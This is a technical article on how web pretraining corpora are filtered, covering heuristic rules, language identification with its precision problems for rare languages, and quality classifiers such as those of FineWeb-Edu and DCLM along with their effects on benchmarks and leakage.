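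It is less clear which kind of edit helps. On FineWeb, allowing only decisions about whole documents gave a score of 45.22, adding line deletion and insertion gave 45.35, and the full set of edits gave 46.14. Editing only the low-quality 78.5% of FineWeb gave 45.59, and editing only the rest gave 45.36. This small difference is consistent with Su and colleagues' finding that poor documents need cleaning more than good ones.

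### Which writing becomes rarer

The rules remove some kinds of writing much more often than others. C4's end-punctuation rule cuts most lines from verse, ingredient lists, timetables and code. Gopher's repetition limits remove songs, and its length limits remove pages that contain only a haiku or an entire long novel. The limit on hash signs removes posts full of hashtags. Formulas and tables of figures can fail the test for letters.

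In FineWeb's tests, the punctuation rule removed 10.1% of tokens, but only 5.8% when it spared documents with no line ending in punctuation. Those documents therefore held about 4% of the tokens. Many were surely menus and keyword spam, but they would also include any unpunctuated poems and plain lists. Sparing them lowered the average score by only 0.13 points.

None of these experiments tested whether models trained on the filtered text write worse poems, songs or recipes. DeepMind's team suggested that repetitive training text may be partly responsible for repetitive model output, but it didn't train models to check. It also credited the variety of formatting in its corpus for some of Gopher's writing ability, again without a comparison. FineWeb's two punctuation rules would make a good test because the resulting corpora differ only in those unpunctuated documents. Researchers could train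 a model on each corpus and compare the verse and lists the models write.

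## How language identification decides which languages a model sees

Many heuristic rules work for only one language. Gopher's test for words such as "the" and "of" removes nearly every page in Turkish, and limits on word length that fit English are wrong for Chinese or German. Pipelines therefore label each page's language before they apply most of their rules. An English pipeline drops every page that doesn't score high enough as English, including some in English dialects. A multilingual pipeline puts each page in the corpus for its label, so a mislabeled page goes into another language's corpus instead of its own.

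### From character sequences to a score

Most large pipelines identify languages using character n-grams, which are runs of n characters. The word "harbour", for example, contains the three-character runs "har", "arb", "rbo", "bou" and "our". Because "our" is also common in French, it is weak evidence by itself. But a paragraph contains hundreds of runs, which together usually indicate one language.

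An identifier such as fastText combines the evidence from all the runs into one number per language, z, and converts these numbers into scores between 0 and 1:

score of a language = e^z for that language / sum of e^z over all languages

Suppose a page in Afrikaans gets a z of 4 for Afrikaans, 3 for Dutch and 0 for English. Its scores are then 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. A pipeline with a threshold of 0.65 keeps the page, but one with a threshold of 0.75 drops it, even though Afrikaans is the correct label.

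The scores always add up to 1, even if the right language isn't among the labels. Without a label for Afrikaans, the same page would score 0.95 for Dutch and pass almost any threshold. A high score only means that the text fits one label much better than the others.

Language identifiers tend to give lower scores to languages with close relatives, so a single threshold is stricter for them. Two older multilingual corpora used the same threshold for every language. mC4, the multilingual version of C4, required a score of 0.7, and CC100 required 0.5.

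### Why most pages with a rare label can be wrong

Let p be the share of crawled pages in a given language. Recall, r, is the share of those pages that the identifier labels correctly, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of all other pages that wrongly get the same label. Precision is the share of pages with the label that really are in the language:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If a language accounts for one page in 10,000, a million pages include 100 in that language. An identifier with a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.001 finds 95 of them, but it also mislabels about 1,000 of the other 999,900 pages as that language. Over nine in ten pages in the resulting corpus are therefore in the wrong language.

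| False-positive rate | Wrong pages per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 48.7% |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 90.5% |

For a precision of 90%, the identifier can make only one such mistake in about 95,000 pages.

This problem doesn't show up in ordinary tests because they contain similar amounts of each language. On a test set with 100 equally common languages, p is 0.01, and an identifier with the error rates in the example would reach a precision of 91%. Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) found a similar gap in practice in *Language ID in the Wild*. They trained identifiers on up to 1,629 languages and got good scores on held-out text. But when people checked the web text the identifiers had collected, the labels were right only about 5% of the time for many of the less common languages. The team attributed this partly to the imbalance between languages,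 and partly to similarities between languages, differences between training text and web text, and overly simple identifiers.

Most test sets are also too small to show that an identifier is good enough. An identifier that makes no mistakes on 10,000 foreign pages could still have a false-positive rate of 0.0003, about 30 times too high. It would have to make no mistakes on roughly 300,000 foreign pages for a tester to be reasonably sure that the rate is no higher than 0.00001.

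### How FineWeb2 adapts to each language

For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues started from the 60% of documents that FineWeb had rejected as not English. They labelled these documents with GlotLID, an identifier that uses the fastText architecture but covers about 1,880 languages instead of 176. With more labels, fewer languages are misidentified as a related language. GlotLID also separates scripts of the same language, and has labels for unsupported scripts and for noise such as badly decoded text.

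The team compared GlotLID with the older 176-language identifier by training models in nine languages on the documents each identifier selected. GlotLID did better for languages with a lot of web text and slightly worse for those with little. The team chose GlotLID for its coverage.

#### Thresholds

Penedo and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language from the scores of its documents:

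threshold = median score − standard deviation

Any result below 0.3 was raised to 0.3, and any above 0.9 was lowered to 0.9. Russian got a threshold of 0.9. Swahili got 0.3, which still removed 64% of the documents labelled as Swahili.

To test the formula, the team trained models at different thresholds. The average score for Swahili was 8.8 with no threshold, 10.9 at 0.3 and 11.6 at 0.544. Small changes in the threshold also moved the score by about a point, from 9.7 with 5% of documents removed to 8.7 with 10% removed, so only the larger gains are meaningful. The formula's threshold fell within the best range for seven of the nine languages. For Hindi it was too high, and models trained near it did no better than one trained with no threshold.

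#### Heuristic rules

The team also adapted the heuristic rules to each language. For average word length, they set limits that remove the same share of a language's Wikipedia as the English limits remove from English Wikipedia. For repetition, they set each limit as many standard deviations from the language's average as the English limit is from the English average. They trained 207 models to compare such methods. In longer runs on six languages, filtering raised the average score by 0.9 points (Thai) to 3.9 points (French).

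One automatic rule, a test for common words, failed badly at first on Dagbani, a language of Ghana with about a million speakers. After language identification, the team had 2 terabytes of text labelled as Dagbani, most of it English and German. The test should have caught this, but the team had taken its word list from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors had copied English articles to translate later, so the list included common English words. With a list from a cleaned version of that Wikipedia, the test removed over 99% of the text.

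#### Wordlists and native speakers

For less common languages, FineWeb2 also checks documents against a list of distinctive words. A word is on a language's list if more than 85% of its occurrences, across reference texts in all the languages, are in that language. For about a third of 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the documents labelled as that language contained no listed word. In these languages, FineWeb2 removed the documents without one unless the web address suggested the label was right. Nigerian Pidgin, for example, shares most of its vocabulary with English, so a page without a listed word could stay if its address contained "naija" or "pidgin".

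Native speakers then checked 2,000 documents in each of three languages:

| Language | Precision before the wordlist | Precision after | Correct documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilaki (Iran) | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95.2% |
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 88.6% |

The wordlist worked well for Bavarian. But it kept about 750 of the 2,000 documents labelled as Moroccan Arabic, and only 31 of those were labelled correctly. Penedo and colleagues blame GlotLID's training data, which represents Moroccan Arabic poorly. They could have required each document to contain several distinctive words instead of one, but this might have removed more correctly labelled documents.

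Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *KréyoLID*, measured that trade-off for French Guianese Creole, which shares much of its vocabulary with French. They mixed 200 Wikipedia articles in the Creole with 9,800 in French and varied the number of distinctive words an article needed:

| Words required | Creole articles kept, out of 200 | French articles kept, out of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 197 | 1,068 |
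| 3 | 176 | 38 |
| 5 | 158 | 4 |
| 10 | 118 | 0 |

They then ran wordlists for several Creoles over FineWeb2, requiring each document to contain five words from the relevant list. Only 7,800 of the 20,400 documents in its Mauritian Creole corpus passed, and most of the rest appeared to be repetitive text from commercial sites. Using the lists, they also found usable pages among those FineWeb2 had labelled as Creole but then removed. For one of the Lesser Antillean Creole labels, 7,400 removed documents passed, compared with 900 in the finished corpus. An author who knows these languages looked through the recovered text and found that most of it was in the right Creole or a close relative. FineWeb2's corpora for small languages can therefore contain a lot of noise and still leave out most of the good text the pipeline found.

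### Tests on real web text

*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) is a language identification test built from the kind of text that pipelines process. Native speakers and other volunteers labelled lines from Common Crawl and from an existing multilingual corpus. The test has 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties, 78 of which have over 100 lines.

The team tested eight identifiers on it and on older test sets, including FLORES+, which consists of clean, professionally translated sentences. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the languages each identifier supports:

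| Identifier | FLORES+ | CommonLID | CommonLID languages supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 79.3 | 68 |
| fastText (218-language version) | 92.2 | 72.6 | 74 |
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 | 96 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 | 76 |
| CLD3 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 55 |
| Franc | 80.4 | 61.3 | 70 |
| FUN-LangID | 86.2 | 57.8 | 86 |
| AfroLID | 67.9 | 43.5 | 23 |

Every identifier scored lower on web text, and GlotLID's score fell by 28 points. CLD2, which Google released in 2013 and trained on web pages, did best on the languages it supports. If languages an identifier doesn't support count as zero, GlotLID scores highest at 60.4, and CLD2 scores 49.5.

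The gap between the two columns probably exaggerates the effect of web text. The test sets cover different languages, and some of CommonLID's labels overlap, such as Arabic, Standard Arabic and Egyptian Arabic. Where volunteers disagreed about which of these labels fit a line, the benchmark includes a copy with each label, so an identifier has to get at least one copy wrong. On the other hand, CommonLID used existing identifiers to find pages for the volunteers. Pages that all of these tools missed could not enter the test, which may make the scores too high.

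The earlier example used a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which gave a precision of 8.7%. GlotLID averaged the same rate on all the test sets combined, for the 76 languages that every identifier except AfroLID supports. The true rate in a crawl depends on which other languages are common there and how similar they are.

The best large language model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-5, came within 2 points of GlotLID on the 76 common languages but scored 66.6 on African languages, against 90.6 for GlotLID. A newer model might do better, but running one over billions of pages would cost far more than running a small classifier.

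### How boilerplate and Bibles mislead identifiers

Many of GlotLID's mistakes in CommonLID are on lines with hardly any ordinary words. It labelled a list of football tags, "Champions League, Liverpool F.C., Real Madrid C.F.", as Banjar, a language of Indonesia. It labelled the title of a Gabriel Fauré piano quartet as Afrikaans and a footnote about boxing records as Scots. Names, dates and abbreviations give little evidence for any language, but GlotLID still has to pick one of nearly 1,900 labels, so the best match is often a rare language.

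Boilerplate confused the volunteers too. They labelled the line "Post a Comment" as Indonesian, Malayalam, Vietnamese, Swahili and English, presumably because they had selected whole pages in those languages, including the button. Leftover menus can also mislead a language identifier, as they can a quality classifier. A long English menu above a short Swahili article may lower the page's Swahili score enough for a pipeline to drop it. A better extractor can therefore save more text in small languages, even if it makes little difference in English.

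Identifiers also learn most languages from a very narrow range of text. Those that cover more than a few hundred languages rely mainly on religious texts for the rarer ones, because the Bible has been translated into over a thousand languages and few other texts have. GlotLID scores 93.0 on Bible text in 927 languages, but it was trained on the same kind of text, and many of these languages have no other text to test it on.

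A language identifier whose only training text in a language is the Bible is likely to recognize sermons in that language more easily than football reports. FineWeb2 fits this pattern. It has text in 1,868 language-script combinations, and for 70% of them, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. This is surely partly because little else exists online in many of these languages. But when Dent and colleagues searched with wordlists, they also found song lyrics in Lesser Antillean Creole, web forums in Réunion Creole and parliamentary reports in Seychellois Creole.

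### From a broad audit to single languages

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer et al., 2022), a manual audit of several large multilingual datasets, became the standard reference for the problem. The auditors found many wrong language labels, along with boilerplate and text that wasn't language at all, and the problems were worse for languages with little text online. Some datasets also used inconsistent or incorrect language codes, so some text had the wrong label even without a mistake by the language identifier. The corpora they examined are now several years old, and FineWeb2's checks address some of the same faults.

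In *SomaliWeb v1*, Dahir (2026) examined the Somali part of HPLT v2, a large multilingual corpus that its developers had already cleaned. Exact duplicates made up 17.3% of the Somali documents. A repair tool changed at least one character in 56.1% of the documents left after removing duplicates and short texts. Dahir counts these as damaged by encoding errors, but the tool's default settings also straighten curly quotation marks, so the share with real damage may be lower.

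Wrong labels were a small problem for Somali by comparison. Dahir combined the HPLT text with two other Somali sources and checked it with langdetect, an older identifier, which rejected only 0.2% of the documents. Somali has about 25 million speakers and much more web text than Gilaki, so its data should contain fewer false positives. This check can't find Somali pages that the original pipelines missed.

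A second test suggests that there may be many. Dahir labelled 200 short texts, 40 of them Somali, and ran three identifiers on them. The 176-language fastText model, which FineWeb and CC100 used, recognized only 3 of the 40 Somali texts. GlotLID mislabelled 11 as unrelated African languages such as Wolof and Kinyarwanda. Langdetect had the highest F1, 0.88, but with so few examples, this is not clearly better than GlotLID's 0.83. Dahir was the only annotator and did not train a language model on the cleaned text.

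### Foreign text in English corpora

Identifiers also let non-English text into corpora that are supposed to be English, which may partly explain why English models can work in other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a fastText identifier over every line of several English corpora. Less than 1% of the text was in other languages, but in the larger corpora this came to hundreds of millions of tokens. Of 200 sampled C4 lines that the identifier had marked as non-English, only 4 were plain English or not language at all.

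The researchers then tested three English models, BERT, RoBERTa and T5, in about 50 languages. In one test, the models had to tag each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. T5 beat a multilingual version of BERT at this in German and Portuguese. After further training on the task, RoBERTa averaged only 2.65 points below XLM-R, a model trained on many languages.

RoBERTa also did better in languages that were more common in its training text. The rank correlation between performance and amount of text was 0.59 for the smaller version and 0.67 for the larger one, where 1 is a perfect match. Similarity to English was a weaker predictor. For T5, the correlation with the amount of text was only 0.13, probably because its tokenizer replaces many characters from other scripts with a placeholder, so the model can't learn much from that text.

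These are correlations, and the languages with the most stray text may have other advantages, such as sharing many names and loanwords with English. Blevins and Zettlemoyer suggest retraining the models on text that is certain to be English, but they note that language identifiers make too many mistakes to produce such text and that there is too much to check by hand. Testing a language with its own alphabet, such as Greek, would be easier because a simple program could remove every line with Greek letters. Researchers could then compare models trained with and without those lines.

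Stray non-English text could matter more today because corpora are much larger. Blevins and Zettlemoyer estimated that 0.22% of T5's training text was not English. The same share of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would be 33 billion tokens, more than the roughly 28 billion used to train each model in FineWeb's filter tests. A stricter English threshold would remove some of this text, and English benchmarks wouldn't show whether the model had become worse at other languages.

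### Whether cleaner text helps small languages

Better language labels and cleaner pages brought no clear benefit to models in an experiment with Basque. *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?* (Artetxe, Aldabe and colleagues, 2022) describes EusCrawl, a corpus collected from 33 hand-picked Basque websites, mostly news sites, using site-specific extraction programs. Native speakers judged 100 documents each from EusCrawl and the Basque parts of mC4 and CC100, without knowing the source. They rated 66% of the EusCrawl documents as high quality, but less than a third of those from the other two. mC4 in particular had many documents that weren't in Basque or weren't in standard Basque.

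The team trained a RoBERTa model on each corpus and tested it on five tasks, such as classifying topics and finding names:

| Corpus | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| CC100 | 416 million | 67.9 |
| mC4 | 1,004 million | 67.2 |
| EusCrawl | 423 million | 66.5 |
| Wikipedia | 66 million | 58.9 |

The first three are too close to rank because scores on some tasks varied by several points between runs. Artetxe and colleagues conclude that size and variety matter more than quality. EusCrawl was furthest behind on sentiment and stance, where the test texts were tweets, which are very different from news.

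The experiment can't isolate the effect of quality, because the corpora also differ in subject matter and mC4 is more than twice as large as EusCrawl. Each model was also trained on its corpus many times over, about 310 times for EusCrawl based on the team's settings, and then trained further on each task. This may have hidden differences that would show up in text generation. Artetxe and colleagues didn't test generation, and they acknowledge that quality may matter more there.

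*Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?* (2024) examined the question again in web-crawled corpora in 11 languages. FineWeb2's experiments favour cleaning. Its heuristic filters raised scores in all six languages that had long training runs, and its models beat those trained on earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages. The Swahili result is the most relevant to language identification, because the score rose by 2 to 3 points after the pipeline had discarded most of the text. The two findings are compatible if a model can learn from untidy Basque but learns little Swahili from pages in other languages. However, Swahili has far more web text than languages like Gilaki, for which FineWeb2's developers lacked enough text to train a model and suitable benchmarks to test one.

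## How quality classifiers choose documents

Text that passes the language and heuristic filters is mostly readable, but much of it is advertising copy, gossip or thin advice. Developers use quality classifiers to remove more of it. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, for example, keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. What counts as quality depends on the training examples developers choose.

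### From Wikipedia to ratings by a language model

Most quality classifiers follow a method that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual form. Developers pick a small set of trusted text and train a classifier to tell it apart from ordinary crawled pages. They then score the whole crawl and keep the highest-scoring pages.

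GPT-3's reference set combined Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI selected pages at random, favoring those with higher classifier scores, so some low-scoring pages stayed in. Meta and Google later used similar classifiers for LLaMA and PaLM, with reference sets based on Wikipedia.

The perplexity filter, another method from the same period, needs no examples of ordinary pages. A small language model trained on Wikipedia or similar text estimates the probability of each word from the words before it. For a page of N words:

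perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If the model gives every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Encyclopedic sentences have low perplexity and keyword lists have high perplexity, so the filter removes the lists. It can also remove good writing that is far from Wikipedia's style, such as dialogue or verse.

The DCLM team compared several filtering methods by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on text that had already passed RefinedWeb's rules. The model trained without further filtering scored 27.5 on CORE. Asking a language model whether each page was useful gave 28.6, a perplexity filter gave 29.0, and a fastText classifier gave 30.2. Repeated runs at this size can differ by a point or more, so the classifier's lead over the perplexity filter is less certain than its lead over no further filtering.

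The fastText classifier learned from about 200,000 positive examples and as many ordinary pages. The positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers written mostly by GPT-4, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum called Explain Like I'm Five. To find out how much this choice mattered, the team trained models of about 7 billion parameters on pages selected with different examples and thresholds:

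| Positive examples | Documents kept | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction answers and Reddit explanations | Top 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Instruction answers and Reddit explanations | Top 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| Instruction answers and Reddit explanations | Top 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| A mix like GPT-3's | Top 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | Top 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | Top 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |

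The MMLU scores are close to chance, so CORE is the better measure here. Switching from a reference set like GPT-3's to question-and-answer text raised CORE by 3.5 points, more than the 2.3-point difference between the loosest and strictest thresholds.

FineWeb-Edu uses ratings from Llama 3 70B instead of a reference set. The model scored 460,000 FineWeb pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding points for each criterion a page met. The prompt focused the ratings on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, because the model might otherwise have rated technical pages, such as research abstracts, highest.

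Rating all of FineWeb this way would have cost far too much, so the team trained a small model to predict the ratings. An embedding model with 110 million parameters turns the text into a vector, and a linear regression turns the vector into a score. The pipeline keeps pages that score at least 3 after rounding. At that threshold, the small model had an F1 of 82% against Llama's ratings. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours on H100 processors. The embedding model takes at most 512 tokens, so a long page's score probably depends only on its opening.

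### Gains and losses on benchmarks

In the FineWeb team's longer training runs, moving from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu raised MMLU from 33% to 37% and ARC from 46% to 57%.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, provide a fairer comparison of the two classifiers, because they applied both to the same pool of 200 billion tokens. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens from each selection:

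| Benchmark | No classifier | FineWeb-Edu classifier | DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 30.3 | 34.3 | 33.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 62.2 | 71.9 | 71.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 34.0 | 42.3 | 39.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.2 | 48.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 59.0 | 60.0 | 63.2 |
| WinoGrande | 56.1 | 57.7 | 58.8 |
| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| PIQA | 71.3 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| Social IQa | 49.9 | 47.9 | 50.7 |
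| Average of all nine | 51.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 |

Both classifiers helped most on ARC. FineWeb-Edu's classifier lowered scores on HellaSwag, PIQA (how to do practical things with everyday objects) and Social IQa (why people act as they do). DCLM's lowered only the PIQA score. Each loss is two points or less and could be due to chance, but the pattern makes sense for a filter that selects school material. FineWeb's developers chose the threshold of 3 as a compromise between knowledge tests and benchmarks such as HellaSwag.

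### Why the filter doesn't copy its reference set

It seems natural to think of a quality classifier as a way to find more text like its reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues argue that this is wrong, and the reason is in the mathematics. Let p_HQ(x) be the density of the reference set at document x, which measures how common such text is there. Let p_LQ(x) be the same for ordinary crawled text. A perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of both would give this score:

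s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x)) = r(x) / (1 + r(x)), where r(x) = p_HQ(x) / p_LQ(x)

The score rises with the ratio r. A page can therefore rank high because similar text is common in the reference set or because similar text is rare on the web. Take two documents:

| Document | p_HQ | p_LQ | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |

Text like A is four times as common as text like B in the reference set, but B gets the higher score because the ratio of A to B is even larger on the web. If the cut-off is between the two scores, the filter removes every page like A.

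A pipeline could imitate the reference set by using importance sampling, which draws pages at random with weights proportional to r. The crawl has 16 times as many pages like A as pages like B, but each page like A has a quarter of the weight of a page like B. The sample would therefore contain four pages like A for each one like B, the same ratio as in the reference set.

#### Stricter filtering and the reference set

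Nait Saada and colleagues tested this by training 350-million-parameter models on pages from RedPajama-V2, a large web corpus. They selected the pages using five reference sets and many levels of strictness. For each model, they measured accuracy on ARC-Easy and loss on the reference set, meaning how badly the model predicted that text.

Stricter selection generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy. With OpenWebMath, however, the strictest selection lowered it, probably because only specialized pages were left. But with four of the five reference sets, the loss fell and then rose as selection became stricter. With two of these, OpenOrca (instructions and model-written answers) and KnowledgePile, the strictest selection gave a higher loss than unfiltered web text. Accuracy and loss improved together only when ARC-Easy itself was the reference set.

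The team then divided KnowledgePile into ten parts by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top-scoring tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth, which most resembles ordinary web text, like document A. The filter had in effect discarded part of its own reference set, and the part it favoured was closer to ARC-Easy in the embedding model's representation.

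Importance sampling did the opposite with OpenOrca. It produced models that predicted the reference set better but scored lower on ARC-Easy.

In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues used OpenOrca to select the best 20% of the crawl, then used that selection as a new reference set to select the top 1% of pages. A model trained on the 1% scored 53.8%, against 50.1% for one trained on the 20%. They take this as evidence that filtered text can be better than the reference set itself, even when the reference set is large enough to train on. However, this reference set was only a loosely filtered part of the same crawl, so the improvement may just come from a second, stricter pass. The result is little evidence that filtered text would be better than a large collection of carefully written text.

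#### A test of what the score measures

The team also proposed a way to check whether a score measures quality in general. If a model trained on clean text predicts dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text does, the clean text must be easier to learn from. The model trained on clean text mostly did predict better when the researchers made text dirty by shuffling the words in some documents, but pages ranked by a classifier showed no such pattern. They conclude that the score is closer to a measure of style or subject. Their test is demanding, because a textbook could teach a model a great deal without helping it predict product descriptions.

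### How much is topic and format

If the score mostly reflects subject and style, choosing pages by subject and style alone should reproduce much of the gain. Wettig and colleagues tested this with WebOrganizer, which sorts pages into 24 topics, such as health and games, and 24 formats, such as tutorials and comment sections. A large Llama model labelled sample pages, and two small classifiers learned to label the rest.

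The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM quality classifiers both increased the shares of text about politics, health, history, and science and technology. They also increased the shares of knowledge articles, tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. FineWeb-Edu's classifier changed the topics more, while DCLM's changed more of the formats. DCLM's kept far more text about entertainment and games than FineWeb-Edu's did, and more comment sections and creative writing. In a separate analysis, FineWeb's developers found that their classifier reduced the share of pages about business, entertainment and travel.

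Wettig and colleagues then built corpora with the same mix of topics and formats as each filtered corpus, but picked pages within each category at random. The mix alone produced 84% of the average benchmark gain and 73% of the MMLU gain for FineWeb-Edu, compared with 35% and 56% for DCLM. FineWeb-Edu's gains therefore come largely from having more pages from certain categories. DCLM's gains depend more than FineWeb-Edu's on which pages the classifier picks within each category, though the experiment can't show what those pages have in common.

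The best mix also depends on the test. The team trained 512 tiny models on different mixes to predict which ones would help. The predicted mix for MMLU contained much more science and technology, while the one for HellaSwag contained more pages about hobbies and fashion and many more tutorials. A mix designed for both tests, with pages picked at random within each category, averaged 54.6 on the nine benchmarks, slightly higher than pages selected by FineWeb-Edu's classifier.

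Combining the two methods worked better still. The team set a quota for each topic and format and used the quality classifier only to rank pages within each group. With FineWeb-Edu's classifier, this raised HellaSwag from 56.0 to 62.5 and left MMLU almost unchanged at 34.2. The loss on HellaSwag was evidently avoidable and came from letting one ranking decide how many recipes and history lessons to keep.

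### Wikipedia style and the educational score

The way a page is written can also raise its score. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had the language model Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles. They told it to keep the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions of each page with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

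The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from the Nvidia classifiers rose by about 0.4. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas examined. At the usual threshold of 3, the rewrite reversed FineWeb-Edu's decision to reject a page in about 6% of cases according to the results section, or 7% according to the abstract. The results section gives 7% for one of the Nvidia classifiers instead. Even 6% is a lot for a filter that keeps about 9% of FineWeb's tokens.

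Some of the higher scores may be deserved, since rewriting can remove clutter and put an explanation in a sensible order. Qwen may also have changed the content of some pages. To check Llama's ratings, the researchers asked master's students to rate 100 pages by the same criteria. The students' ratings were 0.77 points lower on average. The researchers had deliberately chosen pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for typical pages. Still, the gap suggests that the problem comes partly from Llama's ratings, which the small classifier learned to reproduce.

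Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that someone could use this weakness to get propaganda or other harmful text into training data. This would take little effort because any capable language model can do the rewriting.

### Test questions that pass the filter

Benchmark questions often end up on the web, for example on exam preparation sites. A classifier that ranks such pages highly can increase their share of the training text. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, measured this by hiding 35 test questions with their answers among 99,965 FineWeb documents, then ranking all the documents with four classifiers. Fifteen questions came from MMLU, 10 from GSM8K and 10 from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

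DCLM's classifier ranked every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5% of documents. If a pipeline keeps only that 5%, a leaked question becomes 20 times as common in the training text (1 / 0.05). DCLM-Baseline keeps the top 10%, so the factor would be about 10. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the questions high, but less consistently, probably because the positive examples used to train DCLM's classifier are mostly short questions with direct answers.

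Godey and colleagues also found 24% of MMLU's questions word for word in the training data for the open language model OLMo 2, which includes DCLM-Baseline text, but only 1% in the data for its predecessor. The classifier may have contributed to the difference, but the two collections differ in other ways. The search counted stock phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?" as matches.

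The models tested were about 4 to 9 points more accurate on the MMLU questions that appeared in OLMo 2's data than on the rest. Models with different training data showed this gap too, so the matching questions may simply be easier or cover better-known facts.

The DCLM team tested more directly whether leaked questions had caused the high scores. They removed the MMLU and HellaSwag questions they could find in DCLM-Baseline and trained a new model of about 7 billion parameters. The scores should have dropped if leaks had caused them, but MMLU rose from 51.8 to 52.7 and HellaSwag from 77.9 to 78.4. The search could have missed reworded copies, but the result makes it unlikely that leaked questions account for much of DCLM's advantage.

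For their Gaperon models, Godey and colleagues trained a classifier on ratings of accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness. It did not rank the hidden test questions unusually high. In small trials, training on its top 10% of pages gave about the same benchmark scores as training on FineWeb-Edu. The finished models scored below many rivals on benchmarks, but a language model acting as judge rated the quality of their text higher. The team acknowledges that other choices, such as the training method, could have lowered the benchmark scores, so the comparison can't isolate the classifier's effect.

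### Vocabulary shared with the tests

Training text can resemble a test without containing any of its questions. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how closely a corpus matches a benchmark in its word frequencies alone. If Q(w) is a word's share of the benchmark and P(w) is its share of the corpus, the measure is:

cross-entropy = −Σ Q(w) × log₂ P(w)

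A lower cross-entropy means that a corpus matches the benchmark more closely. For example, a benchmark might contain just two words, "energy" (75%) and "kitchen" (25%). If "energy" makes up 1/2 of the words in an educational corpus and "kitchen" makes up 1/8, the cross-entropy is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 bits. If the two shares in the corpus were swapped, it would be 2.5 bits.

The team trained models with 3.36 billion parameters on C4, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu. On all eight benchmarks in the main comparison, the corpora ranked in the same order by word match as by model accuracy. FineWeb-Edu had the closest match and the best score on both parts of ARC. C4, the oldest and least carefully filtered of the three, had the closest match and the best score on HellaSwag and PIQA.

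These corpora differ in many other ways, so Kim and colleagues also varied how closely documents matched the benchmarks' vocabulary within one corpus at a time. They kept the 20% of documents that best matched the combined vocabulary of seven benchmarks and trained models on 70 billion tokens, with three runs per setting. For models with 1.34 billion parameters, the average score on those benchmarks rose by about 4 points with DCLM-Baseline and from 59.1 to 61.9 with FineWeb-Edu. The 4-point gain fell only to 3.4 when they removed documents that shared long passages with the tests. On four other benchmarks, they found no consistent trend as they selected more strictly.

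This selection method ignores whether a page is true, clear or well written. Yet it raised the average score by more than FineWeb's three new heuristic rules did, and the gains came mainly on the tests whose vocabulary it used. A gain of two or three points on a familiar set of benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has found better text. However, the measure did not predict how the corpora ranked on tests of grammar and arithmetic, and the team calls its selection results an upper bound because a developer rarely knows the exact test in advance.

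#### What the models learned

It is hard to fully separate the effect of real knowledge on test scores from the effect of training on text that resembles the test, because a model that reads more science learns both the facts and the vocabulary of science exams. FineWeb-Edu's 11-point gain on ARC is the best evidence for real knowledge. Kim and colleagues searched samples of up to a million documents for 13-word passages from the benchmarks. In FineWeb-Edu, they found such passages for at most 0.06% of ARC questions, so leakage probably doesn't explain the gain. They found them for 1.39% of MMLU questions, a higher share than in the other corpora, so leaked questions may have slightly raised MMLU scores.

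Models can also be compared without exam questions, by measuring how well they predict ordinary text. In tests by FineWeb's developers, models trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia, scientific papers and program code better than models trained on FineWeb, but predicted general web pages and social media worse. The simplest reading of all these results is that a small model learns more about school subjects from educationally filtered text, and less about much else. Questions about films, travel or local businesses would be a better test of that loss than more science questions.

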